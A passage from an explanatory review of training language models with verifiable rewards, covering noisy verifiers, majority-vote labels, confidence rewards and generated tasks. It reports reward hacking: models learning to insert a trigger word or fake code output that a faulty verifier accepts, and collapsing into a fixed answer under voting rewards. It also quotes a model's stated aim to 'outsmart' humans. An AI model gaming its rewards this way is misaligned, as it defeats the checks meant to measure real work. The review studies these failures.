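|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Rule-based verifier on MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Rewards flipped 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong key matched by 30% of wrong answers | 0% | 30% | −0.30 |

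The two MATH-500 rows use error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The last row is invented to show why a wrong answer key is worse than an error-prone verifier. If the key is wrong, no correct answer matches it, so J can never be positive on that question.

Experiments partly support the theory. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was still 0.4. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a J of 0.3 gave final scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The lower score came from the verifier that mostly erred by accepting wrong programs. A training run has a limited budget, so slower learning can lower the final score.

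It also matters whether the errors hit single rollouts or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 small Python problems. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result in a group with probability p, drawing afresh each time a problem came up. A flipped group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the average advantage is

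(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p at 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its strength. Up to that level of noise, validation scores stayed within a point of clean training, though the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points. At 40%, they dropped substantially. Flipping single rollouts lowered scores by about 3.6 points even at a rate of 10%. These errors tended to average out because they were drawn anew each time. Errors in an answer key are fixed and never average out, so the claim in the paper's title applies to unreliable verifiers but not to unreliable answers.

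Unlike random errors, systematic errors depend on what the model writes, so the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of long decimals, with a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its responses with it and otherwise reasoned much as before, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when training without verifier errors, because the model received full marks whether or not its answer was correct. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The verifier made few such errors at the start of training, so measuring its error rate beforehand would have given little warning.

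Systematic rejection of right answers was less dangerous. A verifier that rejected a common way of formatting formulas only delayed training, because the model learned to avoid that formatting. When the verifier rejected right answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

Rule-based verifiers mostly err in the safer direction, by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that over 99% of the answers such verifiers accepted were right, but that they rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest of four mathematics sets. They also rejected a larger share of right answers when a stronger model wrote them. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers during training raised the trained model's average test score from 55.0% to 57.3%. A version of this checker fine-tuned to judge more accurately gave only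 55.6%, because the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted.

Wrong keys are also systematic errors, since they depend on the question. But when the wrong keys are unrelated to each other, no single trick works on every question. This may be why Zhu and Kang saw a loss of 8 to 10 points rather than a collapse like the one with "python".

### When eight questions are enough

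Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared several families of models and found that eight labelled examples could be enough for models with strong pretraining in the field. Others memorised the answers to a small set and needed 512 or more examples before they learned anything that carried over to new questions.

Rahman and colleagues could distinguish models that learned to reason from models that memorised by how soon the reward on the training questions stopped rising, which they call saturation. The reward rose for a long time, along with test accuracy, in models that learned to reason, but reached its ceiling quickly in models that memorised, while their test accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues' model fits this pattern poorly, since it learned to answer its one training question early and still improved on others.

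A second test, which can be run before any reinforcement learning, checks whether the steps of a solution logically support its final answer. In Beth's problem, 96 / 16 supports the answer 6, but 4 + 2 does not. If a model's steps have little to do with its answers, rewarding a right answer mostly makes the model more likely to repeat that answer, and with eight questions it has only eight answers to memorise. The models that later generalised were those whose steps supported their answers. The variety of a model's answers did not predict whether it would generalise.

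Further training could move a model from one group to the other. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had failed to learn from little data was able to do so after Rahman and colleagues trained it to imitate written-out reasoning. Additional pretraining on text from the field strengthened the effect but was not enough without the reasoning examples. Part of the saving in labels is therefore offset by earlier work, because people or a stronger model have to write the reasoning.

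Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% while a measure of this dependence rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The same measure fell on some easier tasks. Questions that a model can answer without reasoning may therefore be poor training for reasoning, even with perfect labels.

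Barber and Denain report that a task costs $200 to $2,000, so even the larger figure, 512 tasks, would cost only about $100,000 to $1 million.

### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The studies show convincingly that a few rewards can bring out skills a small model already has, and that a test score can rise for reasons unrelated to the labels. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models, whose developers have already brought out most of the skills that are easy to bring out and now want the models to solve problems they still fail.

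Some findings probably hold in other settings. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from the same number of questions, up to the largest size they tried, 72 billion parameters, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion. The large training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026) used only 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks available in its 147 environments. The number of tasks may therefore limit training less than their difficulty and the quality of their verifiers do.

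This tolerance for errors is less likely to carry over to harder questions, where the same verifier gives a larger share of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On a question that the model solves half the time, about 2% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. On a question that it solves once in a hundred attempts, the verifier rewards right answers in 0.9% of all rollouts and wrong answers in about 2%, so more than two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. J is 0.88 in both cases, and in theory the model still learns from the harder question if the errors are random. But if the accepted wrong answers share a feature that the model can learn to repeat, the model will come across that feature more often than the solution.

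## Majority votes as labels: test-time reinforcement learning

A developer who has questions but no answers can have the model attempt each question many times, then train it as if its most common answer were correct. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced this method. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

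The vote replaces the answer key, and the rest of RLVR stays the same. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct without outside confirmation. Rollouts that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Despite the name "majority vote", the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. Voting adds almost no compute, since GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for every question.

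Suppose nine of 16 rollouts on the problem about Beth's cookies give the right answer, 6. The pseudo-label is 6, and training proceeds as it would with a real answer key. Now suppose five rollouts give 1.5, three give 6, and the other eight each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is 1.5, so GRPO makes the five wrong rollouts more likely and the three right ones less likely. Half the rewards still match the real key, because the eight scattered answers get 0 either way. *TRUER* (2026) calls this TTRL's "lucky hit" effect. A fairly high share of rewards can therefore be correct even while training suppresses the right answer.

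TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, measured by a vote over 64 answers, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). The trained model's average accuracy on a single answer was higher than the original model's accuracy with 64 votes. Some of this gain may come from recall, since a memorised answer is likely to win a vote, and Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word.

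Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested whether the improvement carries over to other questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote labels on each of three question sets and tested it on recent competition problems. When trained on MATH or on older AIME problems, the model matched its best score with true labels. When trained on the harder *DAPO* questions, it reached about 75% of its final performance with true labels. In all three cases, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

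### Rewarding confidence

Related methods reward the model for confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its confidence is higher when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages this over the response. RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), rewards low entropy, a closely related measure. Neither method compares final answers, so both can score long free-form responses, where a majority vote is impossible.

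Zhao and colleagues compared the rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems. The last two columns are programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

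Voting did as well as true labels in mathematics, and confidence did slightly worse there but better in programming.

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly training and testing on the same questions. The average score over five tests was 50.2% before training. It rose to 55.9% with majority voting, 55.5% with Intuitor and 57.7% with RENT. Rewarding only the required answer format gave 52.8%, as did random rewards, so nearly half of the gain from voting may have little to do with which answers won the vote. RENT's lead over voting came entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

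Confidence has been a poor reward in longer training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards. The best reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench by step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for training on real test results. Scores with all four then levelled off or declined, and the score with Intuitor's reward was down to 9.3% by step 200. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because it is easier to be confident about a short response. Starting with confidence rewards and then switching to real tests was no better than using real tests throughout.

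### Why voting sharpens what the model already prefers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model writes three rollouts, each giving A with probability p. If all three agree, every reward is the same and the model isn't updated. The vote goes two to one for A with probability 3p²(1 − p) and two to one for B with probability 3p(1 − p)².

A win for A pushes the model towards A, and a win for B pushes it equally hard the other way. The average push towards A is therefore proportional to the difference:

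3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)² = 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Averaged over the three rollouts, and leaving out the size of the training step, this is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 the push is +0.048, and repeated training moves p towards 1. At p = 0.4 the push is −0.048, and p moves towards 0. The formula does not depend on which answer is true. With a true label for A, both kinds of split group would push towards A, and the average push would be p(1 − p).

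| Probability of the right answer | Push from a vote | Push from a true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.072 | +0.09 |
| 0.6 | +0.048 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.072 | +0.09 |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives the general result that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

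The table also points to a problem for R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025), in which one model is rewarded for posing questions that split a second model's answers evenly. The second model then trains on its own majority answers. If the labels are correct, an even split is a good target because the model learns most from such questions. But when there are only two possible answers, a majority vote on such a question is no better than a coin toss. The vote is more reliable when half the rollouts agree on one answer and the rest scatter, since a wrong answer is less likely to attract so many votes. The reliability of the labels therefore depends heavily on whether the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

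Drawing more rollouts makes the vote more predictable, which helps only if the commonest answer is right. When the right answer has a probability of 0.6, it wins 65% of votes with three rollouts, 79% with 15 and about 95% with 65. When its probability is 0.4, the figures are 35%, 21% and about 5%. For more than two answers, *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that the chance of a wrong label is at most

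(K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers, G is the number of rollouts, and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over its closest rival. The bound requires Δ to be positive. With ten answers and a lead of 0.2, it guarantees an error rate of about 5% at 256 rollouts, but guarantees nothing at 64.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

Wilson and colleagues found that training on majority votes can turn a wrong majority into a right one, which this calculation alone would rule out. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with true labels and once with votes, using 256 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would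 produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Each update sums the contributions of every question in the batch and applies the total to one model. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wrong labels do more harm if many of them push the model in the same direction.

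Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula for R, the size of the misdirected part of an update relative to the update that true labels would give:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority answer. The term s_e is the typical size of the error from one wrong label, and s_g is the typical size of one question's contribution under true labels. Alignment between questions is ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the true contributions. It is 0 when contributions from different questions have no common direction and 1 when they are identical.

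Suppose that 30% of the votes are wrong, that s_e equals s_g, and that ρ_g is 0.02, close to what the researchers measured on questions with a correct majority. If the errors have nothing in common, a larger batch averages them out, and R falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the true contributions, R falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

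In the experiment, the errors from voting were no better aligned than the effects of random rewards. Across five models, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within measurement error. In a separate test, reversing 20% of the true rewards at random left the average direction unchanged. But reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine between the original and new directions to 0.29, where 1 means they coincide.

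The two kinds of labels nevertheless led to different results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points when the model trained on votes and 26.2 points when it trained on true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as labels, but to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes thus achieved about 90% of the improvement that true labels gave in single answers, but only a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. From votes, the model mostly learned to give its usual answer more reliably. The runs were also short, and Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

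### Gains that rise and then fall

In longer runs with majority-vote labels, Shafayat and colleagues found that test accuracy on the *DAPO* questions peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training with true labels kept bringing slow improvement. The voting reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum reward, since rollouts that all give the same answer all agree with the majority.

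In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of different answers in each training batch shrank rapidly as accuracy collapsed. The model eventually gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and then across batches.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell with both voting and confidence rewards, in nearly all the training settings tested. Early on, training with voting matched or beat training with true labels on three benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards declined. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

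The same study found that training was stable on up to 128 problems but failed on 512 or more, even though a larger set usually protects a model against learning the wrong thing. In a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Once all the rollouts on a problem agreed, they got equal rewards and the updates stopped. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement, which it can reach most simply by giving the same answer to every question.

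This explanation fits Wilson and colleagues' formula. An ordinary pretrained model's errors cancel because they are mostly specific to each question, but a habit of giving one fixed answer repeats the same error on every question, so those errors don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues' 20-step run and the later collapses may therefore show two phases of the same process, although nobody has yet measured the alignment of errors through a full collapse.

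Stability on a small set does not make its labels right, either, because a model can converge on a wrong answer to a problem and keep giving it.

One way Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse was to take all the votes from the original model before training and keep those labels fixed, so that the model could not change its labels by changing its answers. Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary voting, and training was more stable. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but contributed far less to an update in the right direction.

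The other way was to train only on the third of the *DAPO* questions with the strongest majorities. The model kept improving through three passes and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the whole set with true labels. A developer can select these questions without knowing any answers, but the selection discards the hard questions, for which labels are scarcest.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also found that rewards from self-verification, which depend on the model checking an answer rather than on how often the answer occurs, did better. When answers are easier to check than to find, checking can add information that a count of the model's existing answers does not contain.

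### Adding a few true labels

A small number of true labels can be enough to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Holding out 1% of the *DAPO* questions, about 170, gave a stopping point close to the best one. The labels for those questions were not used in training.

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mixes labelled questions with unlabelled ones and uses the labelled ones to decide which majority votes to trust. During a warm-up, the model learns from true labels only, while the system records how the model's pass rate on every question changes from one epoch to the next. For unlabelled questions, the system uses the share of rollouts that agree with the majority as the pass rate. It then trains on the unlabelled questions whose records are most similar to the average record of the labelled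 ones.

| Questions used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method without labels | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, chosen by TraPO | 42.6% |

A thousand questions with true labels were therefore slightly more useful for training than 45,000 without labels. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO did better than training on 45,000 labelled ones. That reduction in labels is impressive, but it may be smaller for other models, because the result comes from the same mathematics-heavy Qwen model that needs very few labels in other experiments.

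TraPO chooses which unlabelled questions to use, and leaves open which questions a developer should pay to have labelled. The two-answer calculation gives some guidance. If the right answer has probability p, replacing a vote with a true label increases the push towards it by

p(1 − p) − p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 2p(1 − p)²

This is largest at p = 1/3, where the vote is usually wrong but the right answer still appears often enough to reinforce. Without the label, a developer cannot see p, only how the votes divide. Unless majorities are wrong more often than right, the best labels to buy are for questions on which the vote is close. This would leave a serious gap, because a question that the model nearly always gets wrong in the same way looks like one it has mastered. Labelling a small random sample of questions with strong majorities would at least show how common such errors are.

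### Repairing the vote

Several methods from 2026 try to make voting safer without labels for the new questions. Ye and colleagues still reward a rollout according to how many others share its answer, but they exclude the final answer's tokens from the training update. The model can then increase its reward only by changing the reasoning before the answer, so it can't just learn to repeat one answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.3% over nine tests with this method, 41.4% with ordinary voting and 43.9% with true labels. The comparison favors ordinary voting, because the researchers used a validation set to pick the best version of the ordinary-voting model from before it collapsed. Faulty reasoning still earns a reward under the new method if it leads many rollouts to the same wrong answer.

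Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may be too small to show the model's most common answer, or that answer may be wrong. Their method addresses the first problem by updating the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is divided. It matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. They accept that one generally cannot detect the second problem without outside information, because the votes look the same whether a firm majority is right or wrong.

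Some systems train a verifier alongside the reasoner to filter the votes. *TRUER* argues that a verifier trained on the same majority answers can learn the same mistakes. It instead uses a separate model to correct the rewards, and keeps that model frozen while the reasoner trains on new questions so that the reasoner's changing answers cannot alter it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors.

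### When votes can replace labels

The choice of model matters as much as the voting method. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used majority votes as labels to train the same model families they had trained on eight labelled examples. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding models for confidence led to collapse in every case.

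The same training on written-out reasoning that let a Llama model learn from eight examples also let it learn from majority votes. For that earlier training, the researchers kept only the roughly 43,500 solutions with correct final answers, so the later training on votes depended indirectly on an answer key, though it used none itself.

Whether voting works also depends on the subject, because votes need short answers that a program can compare. Jin and colleagues point out that two programs can do the same thing with different code, so it is hard to tell when two rollouts agree. Errors shared across many questions are another danger, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where a model has absorbed a widespread misconception.

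Votes can therefore replace most labels when the model already favours the right answer on most questions, its wrong answers differ from one another, and training stops early. These conditions hold in competition mathematics for a model that already knows much of the subject. Even then, the developer needs some true labels to tell when accuracy has started to fall.

The conditions are hardest to meet on questions that nobody has an answer to. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the right answer wins a large vote only if every wrong answer is rarer. That can happen when the wrong answers are spread over many numbers, but one tempting mistake that appears in 5% of rollouts would beat the right answer. Sampling more rollouts would then make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

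## Questions built around a known answer: Golden Goose, RLVE and Absolute Zero

Majority voting is a way to find the answer to an existing question, but it is often easier to start from an answer and build the question around it. Someone who erases most of the numbers from a completed sudoku grid already knows a solution, while whoever receives the puzzle has to search for one. The difference in effort can be very large. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant but may need a very long time to recover them from the product. A developer can therefore label such a question correctly without having a person or a model that could solve it.

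### Hiding steps in a text

*Golden Goose*, from NVIDIA, turns existing text into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 receives a question with its worked solution and removes several consecutive steps that matter to the argument. The removed steps are the correct answer, and GPT-5 writes at least ten wrong replacements of similar style and length. The model being trained sees the text with a gap and nine options in random order, and a program checks which letter it picks.

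In one example, a textbook asks what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulfate solution. The ammonia acts as a weak base and produces hydroxide ions. These combine with the copper to form a solid, which dissolves again in more ammonia and turns the liquid dark blue. GPT-5 hid the first equation:

NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻

In one of the wrong options, the ammonia uses up hydroxide instead of producing it. In another, it produces oxide ions (O²⁻). A simple program can mark the answer by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one, though it could not mark a student's full explanation of the reaction.

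This format works with material that earlier collections had to discard, such as proofs. Golden Goose built over 0.7 million tasks from olympiad problems on the Art of Problem Solving forum, questions from nearly 12,000 university textbooks, and programming problems that had no tests.

Golden Goose also tried having the model write the missing steps, with a language model as judge. Every rollout failed on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because the model ignored the instruction to fill the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. In the multiple-choice format, most tasks were too easy with three options. With nine, over 70% gave both successes and failures in 16 rollouts. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random among nine options would produce such a mix 85% of the time.

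Test scores are better evidence. The developers took two models that had stopped improving on ProRL's questions and trained them further, with and without the new tasks. The table shows how their scores changed, in points.

| Model and subject | ProRL's questions only | Golden Goose tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| 1.5B, programming | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| 1.5B, science | +0.13 | +3.48 |
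| 4B, mathematics | −1.29 | +2.18 |
| 4B, programming | +0.43 | +2.24 |
| 4B, science | −1.52 | +2.40 |
| 4B, overall | −0.79 | +2.27 |

Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the models had learned more than how to pick an option. The smaller model gained most in science, where questions that a program can check are scarcer than in mathematics or programming. The comparison for the 4B model is slightly uneven, because it trained for 270 more steps with the new tasks and 156 more without them. By then, though, further training on the old questions was mostly making the model worse.

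The developers also made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from ordinary web pages. After 100 training steps, the 4B model's average on three security tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice test of threat intelligence, so practice with the format may explain some of the improvement.

### Guessing and elimination

A model can pick the right option without doing the reasoning the question is meant to train. *Golden Goose* lists three of the wrong options for the ammonia question, and a model can rule out two of them by counting atoms, with no knowledge of what ammonia does in water.

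Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, measured how often faulty reasoning earns a reward by reaching the right answer. This happened in 24.1% of the responses they examined on two-option questions and 9.5% on ten-option questions. Training also worked better when the wrong options were more plausible to the model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on two-option questions and tested on ten-option ones scored 39.9% when the wrong option in training was the one it was least likely to choose, and 47.0% when it was the one it was most likely to choose.

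But a very tempting "wrong" option may be right. When Guo and colleagues had a model write new options for 5,000 medical questions, at least one new option meant the same as the correct answer in 222 of them (4.4%), such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. They added a check to catch these. *Golden Goose* used most of GPT-5's tasks without further processing, and one of its examples has this problem. The task is to reserve memory for an array of five integers, and one "wrong" option reserves room for five pointers. On most current computers a pointer is larger than an integer, so that option wastes some memory but works.

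The model in training might learn another shortcut, recognising machine-written text, if the right option comes from a real document and a model wrote all the others. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for this in the Golden Goose data. A classifier that used only surface statistics, such as word length and the share of rare words, scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there is little for a model to exploit. In all ten programming tasks that Xin read, the wrong options differed from the right one by a single token, such as a "<" changed to ">".

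Xin also trained a small model on the data and found no sign that it used the shortcut. This is weak evidence, because the model had hardly learned anything. After 60 steps it got only 28% of four-option questions right, and guessing gives 25%.

The programming tasks have a more basic weakness, which is that the option marked correct may contain a bug. A language model wrote the solutions, and there were no tests to run them against.

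### Programs that generate problems

Labels are more dependable when a program writes the question. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. A sorting environment, for example, can produce a new list every time and compare the model's answer with the sorted list. Once the model does well at the current difficulty, the environment generates harder problems, such as longer lists, so it can keep supplying problems that the model sometimes fails.

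*RLVE* reports that training one of the strongest 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

The gains from RLVE depend heavily on the subject. *Golden Goose* reports that a model trained with RLVE improved a great deal in mathematics but only 0.62 points in science, where the paper's own method gained 3.48. A program that generates sound questions about medicine or economics is much harder to write than one that generates sorting problems.

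Each environment also takes skilled work to build. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) had already collected more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and similar subjects. *RLVE* found that training on more environments improves results on unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to build many more than 400. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues) saves some of the work by converting existing programming problems into environments with adjustable difficulty.

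Combining existing environments may take less work than adding new ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) compared the two approaches on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 49.2 before training. Training on 50 separate environments raised the score to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it to 50.4. Joining the same 50 environments into longer tasks, in varying orders, raised it to 50.8, and joining all 300 raised it to 51.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that the additional 250 separate environments contributed very little.

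### A model that writes its own puzzles

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, the model writes the programs as well. It proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program returns the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. For the input [3, 9, 4], Python returns 6. The system can make three kinds of puzzle out of this:

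- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [0, 6] is also correct, because Python only has to run the program again and see whether it returns 6.
- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It has to work on further inputs that the model has not seen.

The system rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. It needs no questions or answers from people, and it started from a single program that returns its input.

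The same model then tries to solve the puzzles. As proposer, it gets no reward for a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is one minus the pass rate. With eight attempts at a puzzle whose true pass rate is p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the model learns to write puzzles it solves roughly a quarter of the time. The answers come from running Python, so they are no less reliable on harder puzzles. R-Zero also rewards a model for posing difficult questions, but it labels them by majority vote, which is least reliable on those questions.

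Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on questions that people had collected scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. Human questions therefore had a small advantage when both methods started from the same model. A Llama model also gained more from human questions (4.5 points) than from its own puzzles (3.2 points).

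The programming model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 with no mathematics questions in training. Some of this gain probably came from skill the model already had, since other experiments have easily improved the Qwen2.5 models. More encouragingly, larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they stopped training the model to propose better puzzles, the average score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 when they stopped showing the model earlier puzzles and asking for something different, and by 3.5 when they used only the first kind of puzzle. Variety seems to have mattered more than getting the difficulty right.

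No person chooses what such a model practises. In one chain of reasoning, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason to keep human oversight of the process.

### Rewards for predicting text

Ordinary text also contains known answers, since each word is the correct prediction from the words before it. Pretraining already uses these answers, but without having the model reason first. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a 14-billion-parameter model think before each prediction and rewarded it when the prediction matched the text. In one example, a sentence begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size", so a model that reasons correctly about the physics but predicts "magnitude" gets no reward.

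Most words are easy to predict without thinking, so the researchers used a small model to find the uncertain positions and trained only on those. On the hardest positions, accuracy rose from 20.4% for ordinary prediction to 23.8%. The trained model also scored 56.3% on a set of 200 questions, up from 51.2% before the training. After further reinforcement learning on 256 ordinary questions with answers, the trained model scored 58.3% and the original model scored 52.7%. The new training raised the model's starting score but barely changed how much it gained from labelled questions afterwards.

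The text came from 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, which are very different from random web pages. The method also takes a lot of compute. In 1,000 steps, Dong and colleagues trained on roughly 256,000 positions, with eight chains of reasoning for each, while DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Text is plentiful, but a developer could have enough compute to use only a tiny part of it this way.

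Later methods change what counts as a good prediction. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next segment of text as the answer instead of the next token. *RLP* (2025) gives partial credit, by measuring how much a thought helps:

reward = log(probability of the actual next token with the thought) − log(probability without it)

If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. The model can therefore learn from a position even when none of its thoughts makes that token the most likely one. All these methods reward the model for predicting what an author wrote, including the author's mistakes.

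### Joining solved questions

Old questions with trustworthy answers can also be used to make new ones. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joins two questions so that the model needs the answer to the first before it can start on the second. One of its questions is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the sum is 7. When this is joined to the problem about Beth's cookies, the sum is called X, and Beth bakes Y batches instead of four, where Y is 3 less than X. The answer is still 6 cookies per person.

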